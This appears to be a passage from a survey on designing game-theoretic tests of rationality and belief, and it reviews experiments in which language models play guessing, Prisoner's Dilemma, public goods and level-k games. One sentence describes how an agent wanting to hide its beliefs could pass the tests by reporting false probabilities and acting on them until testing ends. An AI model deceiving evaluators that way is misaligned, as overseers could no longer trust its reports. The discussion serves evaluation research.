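The action usually added little information to the stated probability. Including it reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but by only about 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, the uncertainty range for that average included zero. The reduction was largest for heart disease, averaging 16 per cent across the models. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly failed to do so only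 for Llama on fever.

Some of the discrepancy may come from noise in the reports. If a model has a fairly steady estimate of 34 per cent but reports 30 per cent in one session and 40 per cent in another, its action can provide information about the estimate that a single report doesn't. Averaging several reports for each patient would help show how much of the discrepancy is due to noise.

A model can also act consistently on probabilities that contradict one another. Yamin and colleagues compared each model's overall probability for a patient with the probability implied by its answers after they revealed one more fact about that patient. The gap was typically much larger than for a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

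Passing the tests shows only that some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. An agent that answers every question at random passes the test for extra information because its actions contain no information. A sophisticated agent that wanted to hide its beliefs could pass both tests by reporting false probabilities and choosing as if they were true until testing ended.

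## Designing a test that an agent could fail

Random choices would usually pass a budget test with many goods. To design a test that an irrational agent would probably fail, a forecaster has to set the game, the payoffs, the actions the prediction excludes, the allowance for mistakes and the number of trials before the agent moves. A forecaster who sets any of these after seeing the choices can make almost any prediction appear to succeed.

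### Fixing the payoffs

The forecaster starts by recording what each outcome is worth to the agent and why they believe this. Having told the agent to maximise its points is weak evidence by itself. Choices that don't require the agent to guess anything about anyone else give better evidence. In the opening game, the experimenter can replace the opponent with a program that always plays left, tell the agent so and see whether it chooses top. If it doesn't, it has misread the table, doubts the experimenter or is pursuing something other than points. Any of these would spoil a later test of its beliefs about a rational opponent.

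It helps to pick a prediction that uses only the ranking of outcomes, as the one about bottom does. The excluded action should also lose the agent a substantial number of points. An agent that is certain its opponent is rational gives up at least 2 points on average by playing bottom. Errors of less than half a point throughout the table would not reverse the prediction.

### Ring games

The game has to separate each layer of belief in rationality from the next. This is hard with two players, because changing the agent's payoffs changes its incentives, what its opponent expects it to do, what the agent thinks the opponent expects, and so on.

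Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, avoided this problem by placing four players in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on its own choice and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action. Kneeland used two versions of the ring that differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that a different action is dominant in each.

A simplified ring with two actions shows how this works. Players 1, 2 and 3 have these payoffs in both versions:

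| | Next player picks A | Next player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 8 | 2 |
| Pick B | 0 | 6 |

Whatever player 1 does, player 4 gets 10 for A and 5 for B in version 1, and 5 for A and 10 for B in version 2. The agent plays each position in turn, in both versions. If it cannot predict the next player's choice and treats A and B as equally likely, it picks A, which gives it 5 on average, compared with 3 for B.

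| Agent's position | Rational, no layers of belief | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, then B | A, then B | A, then B | A, then B |
| 3 | A both times | A, then B | A, then B | A, then B |
| 2 | A both times | A both times | A, then B | A, then B |
| 1 | A both times | A both times | A both times | A, then B |

An agent in position 3 has the same payoffs in both versions, so it has a reason to switch only if it thinks about what player 4 will do. An agent in position 1 must think three players ahead to find a reason to switch.

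In Kneeland's experiment, 93 per cent of the subjects were rational, and 71 per cent were rational and believed that others were. For 44 per cent the data supported a second layer of belief, and for 22 per cent a third or more. Answers in the guessing game set only an upper limit on an agent's layers of belief. Kneeland's figures are more informative because a switch in the right direction is also evidence for a lower limit.

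That lower limit assumes that a player who does not reason as far as player 4 makes the same choice in both versions. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and Kneeland describes it as considerably weaker than the assumptions behind other designs. It may be less likely to hold for a language model, which can change its answer because the wording of a prompt has changed. The experimenter can check this by adding a third version, in which player 4 gets 12 for A instead of 10. A is still dominant, so an agent that switches is responding to something other than player 4's incentives.

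The choice of game can also distort the result. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that games may affect the measured order of rationality so much that they invalidate it. They propose a new class, the e-ring games, and compare the same people's results in these and in standard games. An agent that simply picks the row with the largest total would look like a deep reasoner if that row were always the right answer. In the simplified ring, row A has the larger total, so such an agent never switches in positions 1 to 3.

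Counting rounds of elimination can go badly wrong in games where players take turns. *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?* (Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg, 2017) uses a game in which an agent and a partner alternate in choosing whether to stop or pass, with two turns each.

| How the game ends | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| The partner stops at its first turn | 0 | 1 |
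| The agent stops at its second turn | 1 | 0 |
| The partner stops at its second turn | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 0 |

An agent that plans to pass and then stop gets at most 1, but it would get 2 by stopping at once, so the plan is irrational whatever the agent believes. Yet backward induction removes the plan only in its fourth and final round. An experimenter who scored the agent by that round would conclude that it might be rational with two layers of belief.

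Brandenburger and colleagues develop a method that avoids this mistake and apply it to the centipede game, a longer stop-or-pass game. Over a series of these games, the first player's choices can distinguish any number of layers from the next higher number. The second player's choices can do this only with extra assumptions about beliefs, so the experimenter should have the tested agent move first.

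### Doubting an opponent or failing to predict it

An agent that stops short in a ring game may doubt that the others are rational. Or it may trust them to be rational and still be unable to work out what they will do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed a pair of games to tell these apart. Participants chose rows, and their own payoff comes first in each cell. This is the large game:

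| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| b | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| c | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| d | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

And this is the small one:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| b | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| c | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

In the small game, A is strictly dominant for the opponent. A participant who trusts the opponent to be rational plays c and gets 12.

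The large game is worth more to a participant who can follow the opponent's reasoning. In level-k reasoning from a random starting point, the opponent always chooses B or C, since C is best against a random row, B is best against a, and C is best against b. Whatever mixture of B and C the participant expects, at least one of rows a and b pays 12.13 or more on average. But A and D are rational choices too, because A is best against c and D is best against d. A participant who knows only that the opponent is rational can't rule out A, against which row a pays nothing, and so may well prefer the small game.

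Doubt about the opponent's rationality doesn't produce the same preference. Suppose a participant can follow the opponent's reasoning but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent picks at random. Row a in the large game is then worth at least 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.1. The best row in the small game is worth 0.3 × 6.67 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.4. The doubt lowers the small game's value more than the large game's.

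Halevy and colleagues ran the experiment online with 235 students at the University of Toronto. Each student chose a row in both games, and in two control games of the smaller size, against an undergraduate and against a doctoral student in economics. They then made a series of choices between playing a game and taking a sure amount, from $8 to $14 in steps of 25 cents. After dropping people whose answers did not fit rational play, the researchers had 322 comparisons from 161 participants. Participants valued the small game at least as highly as the large one in 52.8 per cent of these comparisons. After correcting for a general preference for small games, the figure was about 49 per cent. Among choices by people who seemed to believe that their opponent was rational, it was 64 per cent.

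These figures include ties, some of which may be due to rounding. A participant with equilibrium beliefs values the large game at only 13 cents more than the small one, about half a step on the list. But level-k reasoners who are sure of B or C should see a difference of at least a dollar, so rounding is unlikely to explain most of the result. Roughly 70 per cent of participants fell into the same category against both opponents. Of the rest, more had trouble predicting undergraduates than doctoral students.

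An experimenter could ask an AI agent to put a price on each of the same two games. If the agent prefers the small game, telling it that its opponent is rational probably won't help it in the large game.

### Stating what the prediction excludes

Before play, the forecaster lists the excluded actions. A long list makes the prediction risky, and a short one makes success cheap. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studied a score that takes account of this:

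predictive success = hit rate − share of possible outcomes that the theory allows.

| Choices that fit | Actions allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 5 of 100 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| 98 per cent | 90 of 100 | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 |
| 100 per cent | 100 of 100 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

An agent that chose at random would give any theory a score of about 0, because on average it would choose the allowed actions at a rate equal to their share of the list.

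The simplified ring has eight choices and so 256 possible patterns. Rationality alone fixes only the two choices in position 4, which leaves 64 patterns, or 25 per cent. Adding the exclusion restriction leaves 15 patterns, or about 6 per cent, in which the agent switches its choice up to some distance from player 4 and repeats it beyond that. If 80 per cent of sessions fit one of the 15, the score is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. Rationality alone would have to fit 99 per cent of sessions to score as well.

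In 1987, Stephen Bronars introduced a measure of power for tests of consumer choice: the probability that random choice would fail the test. When every action is equally likely, power is 1 minus the share of actions the prediction allows, so the two forecasts at the top of the table have a power of 95 and 10 per cent. Testing a prediction in more games can raise its power. If the prediction allows 90 of 100 actions in each of 22 games and must hold in all of them, random choice fails about 90 per cent of the time.

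The score and the power both depend on the list of possible actions. Adding 900 absurd actions that the second forecast excludes lowers its allowed share from 90 to 9 per cent. Its score then rises from 0.08 to 0.89 and its power from 10 to 91 per cent, though neither the theory nor the agent has changed.

The strategy set of an agent that acts by writing text includes this padding, because almost all of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token messages are gibberish. The forecast "the agent will reply in grammatical English" excludes nearly every possible message, so it would score close to 1 and have nearly perfect power, even though it has nothing to do with rationality. Uniform random play is a poor comparison here because nobody thought the agent might produce random tokens.

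The forecaster should first sort the agent's messages into moves, using a rule fixed in advance, and then choose baselines that write sensible text but ignore the payoffs. One baseline always takes the first option. Another is the same model shown a payoff table with the numbers shuffled. If the agent avoids the row labelled "bottom" just as often after the shuffle, the payoffs do not explain why it avoided that row before.

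### Measuring how much a flexible theory rules out

Selten's score needs an exact list of what a theory allows. Many theories of behavior are formulas with adjustable numbers, and *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) points out that the score is uninformative for these. The exact predictions of such a formula have zero volume in the space of possible data, so every formula gets an allowed share of zero, however much behavior it can approximate.

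Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure approximate fit instead. They generate many imaginary data sets at random, fit the theory to each as well as possible, and compare its error with that of a naive rule that has nothing to adjust:

restrictiveness = average of (theory's smallest error ÷ naive rule's error).

A value near 0 means the theory can fit almost any data. The researchers report it alongside completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the theory achieves on real data.

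They applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, in which people can give distorted weights to probabilities. The data were the sure amounts that people considered as good as particular lotteries.

| What the theory may adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and two features of the probability weights | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| The two features of the probability weights only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
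| Value of money only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full theory fits the real data almost perfectly, but it also achieves 71 per cent of the possible improvement on imaginary data. With one fewer adjustable number, the theory is only slightly less accurate and rules out many more possible results.

The same researchers examined first-time play in 466 games with three actions per player. A model that mixes players of different reasoning levels was very restrictive and fitted real choices much better than imaginary ones. A simpler model, in which everyone responds with some error to an opponent who picks at random, was even more restrictive and fitted the real choices better.

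The result depends on how the analyst draws the imaginary data. Fudenberg and colleagues treat this as a matter of judgment, like the choice of alternatives when calculating a test's power. Slight changes to the distribution changed the result from 0.29 to values between 0.17 and 0.41. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) add in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* that theories look more restrictive over a continuous range of situations than over a finite set, so the forecaster should report which one they used.

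Fitting a theory's adjustable numbers to the choices under test is another way to decide after the fact. Einsiedler instead draws them from values that earlier studies support. Prospect theory then keeps 66 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which outcomes below expectation count for more, keeps only 3 per cent, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. Someone forecasting an AI agent's choices can likewise estimate its risk aversion in one set of tasks and fix that number before the game.

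### Allowing for mistakes

A rational agent may occasionally misread a table, so a prediction is too strict if a single mistake refutes it. The simplest solution is to allow the agent to take an excluded action in a fixed share of trials, say 5 per cent. The forecaster can estimate this share from how often the agent makes mistakes in the easy choices against a known program.

Another approach is to accept any action that lowers the agent's payoff only slightly, but the effect of a small tolerance can grow as the reasoning is repeated. Take the guessing game from 0 to 100 with squared losses and a target of two thirds of the average. Suppose everyone accepts any number within 5 of a best response and expects the same of the others. With each round of reasoning, the highest acceptable number falls to 71.7, then 52.8, then 40.2, but it never goes below 15. Without the tolerance, it would approach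 0. If the target were nine tenths of the average, the same tolerance would keep it from going below 50.

Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, count an action as good enough if it is among the player's k best, which requires only a ranking of the actions. They prove that about 37 per cent of games with many players have no equilibrium in which every player picks a single action. Yet almost all games with many players have an outcome in which one player takes its second-best action or better and everyone else takes the best. A very small allowance can therefore let a theory make predictions where it had none, but if the allowance is too generous, the theory rules nothing out. In the opening game, k = 2 still excludes bottom against an opponent who plays left or centre, while k = 3 excludes nothing.

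Experimenters most often use quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It adds a random error to each action's payoff. Each player takes the action with the highest resulting payoff and correctly anticipates how often the others take each action. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that this model can explain any distribution of behavior in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the errors.

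In the opening game, suppose the agent plays bottom 90 per cent of the time and top otherwise, and its opponent always plays left, which is the opponent's best response. The agent gets 3 from top and 0 from bottom, so it usually makes the worst choice available. Now add an error to the payoff from bottom that is +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, but it makes bottom the best row exactly 90 per cent of the time. The theory then fits the data perfectly, and with a suitable error it would fit any other data equally well.

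Limiting the errors lets the theory rule out some behaviour again. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop the random payoffs and put conditions directly on how choices respond to expected payoffs. An agent must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and must choose an action more often when its payoff rises. Against an opponent who always plays left, bottom must then be the least frequent of the three rows, so a frequency of a third or more refutes the theory. This prediction is still much weaker than saying the agent never plays bottom.

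A forecaster can also compare an agent's choices across games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) derives inequalities that these choices must satisfy if the distribution of errors stays the same. In the simplest case, if the experimenter raises the payoff from bottom by 1 and changes nothing else that the agent expects, the agent can't choose bottom less often. The agent in the example would fail if it chose bottom 80 per cent of the time after the change, down from 90 per cent. The forecaster must assume that the distribution of errors is the same in both games, but needn't assume anything about its shape.

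*Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) uses Matching Pennies to show that predictions are sharpest when the distribution of errors is known. Without errors, rationality rules out nothing in this game. Suppose that each player belongs to a large population, that the game pays 1 or 0, and that everyone knows the errors are spread evenly between −2 and 2. Then 9/32 of the population have errors so large that they choose heads whatever they expect, and the same share always choose tails. Once everyone allows for this, the smallest possible share choosing heads rises from 28 to 40 to 45 per cent and approaches a half. The theory now predicts an even split, which data can refute. In a lopsided version of the game with much smaller errors, hardly anyone makes the same choice whatever they expect, so the lower limits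 stay near zero and the theory rules out almost nothing.

Asking for beliefs as well as choices helps show which assumption failed when a prediction is wrong. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, argue that choices alone would give a weak test of their model, which allows errors in both actions and beliefs. They had people state beliefs and choose actions several times in each game in a family, without feedback. People chose an action more often when its expected payoff rose, but for some ranges of stated beliefs, players in one of the two roles took the worse action more often than not.

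### Deciding how many trials to run

The number of trials needed depends on which rival hypothesis the forecaster wants to detect. Suppose the forecaster predicts that the agent will not choose bottom, but allows 5 per cent for mistakes.

| | 20 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fails if bottom appears | 4 times or more | 11 times or more |
| Chance of failing an agent that plays bottom 5 per cent of the time | 1.6 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
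| Chance of passing an agent that picks rows at random | 6 per cent | almost none |
| Chance of passing an agent that plays bottom 15 per cent of the time | 65 per cent | 10 per cent |

Twenty trials are enough to detect an agent that chooses at random, but detecting one with a modest tendency to choose the excluded row takes around a hundred.

These figures assume independent trials. Giving the same prompt a hundred times to a model set to give its most likely answer amounts to roughly one trial. Starting fresh sessions, reordering the rows and changing the labels make the trials closer to independent. The experimenter should also fix the stopping point in advance, because checking after every trial and stopping when the results look favorable raises the rate of false results above the figures in the table.

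### Refutations that someone can check

More trials don't help if nobody can work out whether the observed behavior conflicts with the theory, which is a practical problem with 10 to the power of 10,101 strategies. In *Tractable Falsifiability*, Ronen Gradwohl and Eran Shmaya propose a stricter version of the usual requirement that a theory be refutable. Whenever an observation contradicts the theory, there must be a short proof of the contradiction, with "short" defined as in computational complexity theory. Some economic theories are refutable in the ordinary sense but fail this requirement.

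Many of the predictions in the earlier games have short proofs, even where the set of possible strategies is enormous. It takes two comparisons to show that defecting in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma beats cooperating, however many rounds came before. An agent's purchases can be shown to contradict one another by listing the purchases that form a cycle.

Predictions about long tasks can be hard to refute. Suppose an agent can make any of ten tool calls at each of thirty steps, and the result of every call is fixed. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences. One prediction is that the agent will give up only if no sequence completes the task. If the agent gives up, a single working sequence refutes this prediction, and anyone can check that sequence by running it once. Another prediction is that the agent will attempt the task only if some sequence completes it. If the agent attempts the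 task, refuting this prediction requires showing that all 10³⁰ sequences fail. That may be feasible only if the task has a known obstacle, such as a necessary file that the agent has no permission to open, so the experimenter should build one in.

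## Reading the results of games played by language models

When a language model makes a choice that a prediction ruled out, there are at least five possible explanations. Suppose a model plays the guessing game from 0 to 100 with squared losses. A forecaster predicts that it will answer 0, and it answers 33.

| Explanation | How it could produce 33 | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Different payoffs | The model is trying to answer as a typical person would | The model makes the best choice against a program whose number it knows |
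| Low expectations of the others | The model expects an average of 50 | The experimenter tells the model what the others will choose, or uses a game in which it doesn't matter |
| Reasoning error | The model means to take one more step and miscounts | Every step in its written working is correct |
| Recall of a published game | The model has read that 33 is a common answer | The experimenter changes the numbers so that the published answer is wrong |
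| Sensitivity to wording | The model would answer 20 if the same rules were phrased differently | The answer stays the same across several equivalent wordings |

An agent with different payoffs or low expectations may be fully rational. A model that has read the solution to a famous game can repeat it without working anything out, which can make the model look more rational than it is.

### Games in which expectations don't matter

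Low expectations are the easiest explanation to exclude, because the experimenter can choose a game with a strictly dominant action. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the instructions from an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with people. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Defection is strictly dominant in a one-round match.

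The researchers described the one-round match in two ways. In one version, they stated the number of rounds. In the other, they stated that a dice roll after each round would decide whether the match continued, with the chance of continuing set to zero. The game is the same in both versions, but some models played it very differently depending on the description.

| Percentage of choices that were cooperative | Fixed number of rounds (one) | Dice roll with no chance of a second round |
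|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| o1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 |

For four of the six models, the experiment refuted the hypothesis that the model is rational and cares only about its own points. Concern for the other player's points could explain some cooperation, but a fixed level of concern can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated under one description and usually defected under the other, so the wording must have affected its choices.

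These results call for caution because each model's figure rests on only 32 choices. The models also played longer matches in the same session, which may have affected their choices here. The prompt described each model as an undergraduate at UCLA, so a model may have been imitating how a student would choose. The near-perfect defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fits the prediction, but recalling the known answer would produce the same result, since this is probably the best-known game in the literature.

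In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used a public goods game, which also has a dominant action. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on every token they put in. In the last round, a player who cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

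Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the temperature, numerical precision, training and framing, which gave 360 combinations, each with 24 groups of four. People in a comparable experiment began by contributing about half their tokens and gave about 0.9 fewer each round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. When Teo made the final round explicit, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one.

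Teo concludes that these models are static level-k players. On this view, training ties a level of reasoning to each kind of game, and the model keeps to that level without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the end. The flat contributions alone don't establish this, because a rational agent with different payoffs could also produce them. Each token contributed gives the other three players 1.2 tokens in total, so a rational agent that values their tokens more than half as much as its own should contribute everything in every round, including the last.

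Other results from the largest model count against this simple version of the payoff explanation. The model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end. When Teo told it the others' average contribution, it gave about half a token more for each extra token they gave. An agent with a fixed concern for others would do neither. The model might instead prefer to give when others give, which would still be a payoff explanation, or it might have learned that people cooperate in long relationships. Teo accepts that "static level-k player" describes the models' behavior and not what they compute.

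The finding may not extend to stronger models either. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did switch to defecting in the last round of a finite game.

### Guessing games and recall

Teo also had 30 copies of each model play the guessing game, in which the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. This design can't show that a model is irrational because, as Seel and Tsakas showed, a player can justify any number below 100 when only the winner gains. The answers can only show whether models behave like level-k players who start from 50 and therefore answer 33.3, 22.2 or 14.8.

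The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the upper limit after two rounds of elimination in the version with squared losses. The model may have started the standard derivation and stopped early, or it may have repeated a number from a text about the game. Teo's results don't show which, because the experiment used the published game with its original numbers.

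Another result shows that a single answer is weak evidence of a model's depth of reasoning. The model with 3 billion parameters answered about 0.91 when Teo stored its weights in four bits each, 44.51 with eight bits and 39.16 with sixteen. Under squared losses, 0.91 would survive eleven rounds of elimination and 44.51 only one, but rounding the weights more coarsely is unlikely to have given the model ten more layers of belief in rationality.

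Teo reports that larger models reason more deeply (p = 0.042), but only after leaving out the models with 3 and 32 billion parameters. The remaining four models are in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. According to Teo, a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues found that more capable models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people. A guess of 18 may reflect deeper reasoning or a belief that the other players reason deeply.

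Earlier work often skipped these questions and scored models by how far their play was from equilibrium. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model play six games, including the guessing game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Vicuna, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

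The benchmark's scoring treats a best response as a mistake. If the others' average is 60, the best answer is 40, but the benchmark gives a higher mark to 0. A model would get full marks for repeating a memorised solution but lose marks for correctly predicting its opponents and responding to them. This is less of a problem in the benchmark's second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value there never does worse than any other bid, so a different bid is harder to explain by low expectations of the other bidders.

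### Games built to separate levels of reasoning

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to deal with recall. It cites two studies from the same year that suggest recall is a serious problem. In one, models did much worse when random payoffs replaced those of well-known games. In the other, researchers changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium moved, but models kept playing the familiar strategy.

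Zhang and Sarkar also point out that many games can't be used to identify a player's level. Suppose two players divide a pool of items, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to claim the rest. If level 0 claims three items out of ten, level 1 claims the other seven and level 2 claims the first three again, so nobody can tell a level-2 player from a level-0 player by its claim.

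They therefore require each level, up to some maximum, to choose a different action. They adapted three published games to meet this condition and built a new game for five players in a ring. In the undercutting game, they changed the numbers so that the published solution is no longer best.

| Game | Actions | Payoff | Choices at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting | 50 to 70 | Own number, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 if it is exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
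| All-pay auction | 0 to 10 | The higher bid wins 12 and a tie gives each 6, but both players pay their bids | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Demand | 1 to 20 | Each gets its demand if the total is at most 20; otherwise the lower demand gets 80 per cent and the higher gets nothing | 20, 19, … 11, 9 |
| Ring | 1 to 20 | Own number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

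In the first three games, a model could spot the pattern after two steps and keep adding or subtracting the same amount. The ring game can reveal this shortcut because it gives the wrong choice at level 4. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to choose 11. Subtracting 3 again gives 8, which earns 18 with the bonus, but choosing 18 earns 21.

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. Each model faced each opponent 20 times in each game under four conditions, for about 3,200 trials per model. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the other three, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, and the amount of randomness in those moves varied by condition.

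The table shows how often the models made the best choice when they knew the opponent's level. Choosing at random would give the best choice between 5 and 9 per cent of the time.

| Model | Undercutting | All-pay auction | Demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 41.1 |

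This condition could refute the hypothesis that a model can work out a described opponent's choice and respond to it. For three models the hypothesis did well. The ring results are the most convincing, because neither recall nor simple extrapolation would produce the right numbers. (They exclude the level-9 opponent, against which the right answer is 20, the same as the level-0 choice.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were unusually regular. Its answers were within one level of the correct answer in at least 91 per cent of trials in every game, and at the deeper levels it consistently stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the numbers in each model's written reasoning. Sonnet's individual steps were nearly always correct best responses, but it took too few steps. It also acted on the belief it stated, so the error was in counting the steps.

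Sonnet's errors could come from the opponent's depth or from the prompt's wording, since they appear beyond roughly the level where the wording changes. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt described their sophistication in ordinary sentences. From level 4, it gave a number, as in "Your opponent is Level 5", and explained that each level best responds to the one below. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations, but an experimenter could do so by also giving the level as a number for lower-level opponents.

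### Best response and common belief in rationality

Telling a model its opponent's level rules out low expectations of the opponent as an explanation for the model's play. But a model told that its opponent is at level 5 can work out what the opponent will do without believing that the opponent is rational or has any beliefs about the model. The score therefore measures how well the model finds a best response. It doesn't test common belief in rationality, which concerns what a model expects of an opponent whose level it hasn't been told.

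The demand game shows how far apart the two can be. A demand of 20 always gets nothing, and a demand of 10 always gets at least 8, so the first round of deletion removes 20 and everything from 1 to 7. A demand of 19 gets something only against 1 or 20, so the second round removes it. Each later round removes the next number down until 13 goes in round 8. The demands from 8 to 12 survive. (Against 8 the best demand is 12, against 9 it is 11, against 10 it is 10 and against 11 it is 9. A demand of 8 ties for best if the opponent demands 11 with probability 1/4 and 12 otherwise.)

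Zhang and Sarkar count 19 as the right answer against a level-0 opponent, 18 against level 1, and so on down to 13 against level 6. All seven answers conflict with common belief in rationality. A model that ignored the description of its opponent, trusted it to be rational and demanded 10 would be marked wrong at every level. The scoring is correct, because a model with good information about its opponent should use it. But a high score in this game is not evidence that the model would expect rational play from an opponent it knows nothing about.

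No bid in the all-pay auction could test common belief in rationality, because all eleven bids are rationalizable. Each bid from 1 to 10 is the best response to the bid below it, and 0 is the best response to 10. The even numbers in the undercutting game form a similar cycle. Deletion removes the odd numbers one at a time, starting with 69, but keeps all eleven numbers that correspond to a level. In the ring game, deletion removes only 1 to 9. Without the stated levels, a model could therefore choose any action on the level-k path in these three games and still be rational. Stating the level fixes the model's expectations, so the prediction allows only one action.

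### Opponents known only by their past moves

The models' scores fell sharply in some games when they had to infer the opponent's behavior from 30 past moves. Even when the opponent's moves were least random, the models were right only 10 to 18 per cent of the time in the all-pay auction and at most 2.5 per cent of the time in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as a failure to infer the opponent's level, but they score the models as if the opponent always makes its most common move, even though the moves the models saw varied.

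In the all-pay auction, this makes a large difference. Under the formula that generated the moves, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63 per cent of the time, 6 about 23 per cent and 7 about 9 per cent, and most of its other bids are higher. The study counts 6 as the right response, but a bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average against this opponent, while 7 earns 3.9 because it also beats bids of 6.

The same calculation for the other opponents gives these results:

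| Opponent's level | Bid that counts as right | Bid with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random bids) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 to 8 | one above the opponent's usual bid | two above the opponent's usual bid |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

A perfectly rational player with enough information would therefore be "right" about 10 per cent of the time and within one level about 90 per cent of the time. The four models scored close to this. They were right only 10 to 18 per cent of the time and within one level 78 to 90 per cent of the time.

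The demand game has the same problem. A level-3 opponent most often demands 17, so the study counts 16 as right. But the opponent demands 17 less than half the time, and when it demands 16 or less, a player who demanded 16 usually gets nothing. A demand of 16 earns 5.7 on average, while 13 earns about 9.4. The demand the study counts as right doesn't have the highest average payoff at any level, although it comes close against a level-9 opponent.

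Scores in the undercutting game were much higher, at 80 to 91 per cent, but the models did badly against the level-9 opponent. In 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, where the study counted 50 as right. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice. But this opponent chooses 52 only about 76 per cent of the time, so 50 earns an average of 68.3, while 70 always earns at least 70. (Choosing 68 would earn very slightly more.)

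The models look worse in the ring game. A player who maximised its average payoff would usually agree with the scoring at only four of the nine levels that count. The models agreed with it in 55 to 66 per cent of trials, so they probably sometimes responded to the most common move and ignored the rest, which lowered their average payoff.

Zhang and Sarkar also found higher scores in trials where a model's reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40 per cent in trials with such a description and 19 per cent in trials without one. Since the scoring often rewards the inferior action, this doesn't show that such reasoning earned the models higher payoffs.

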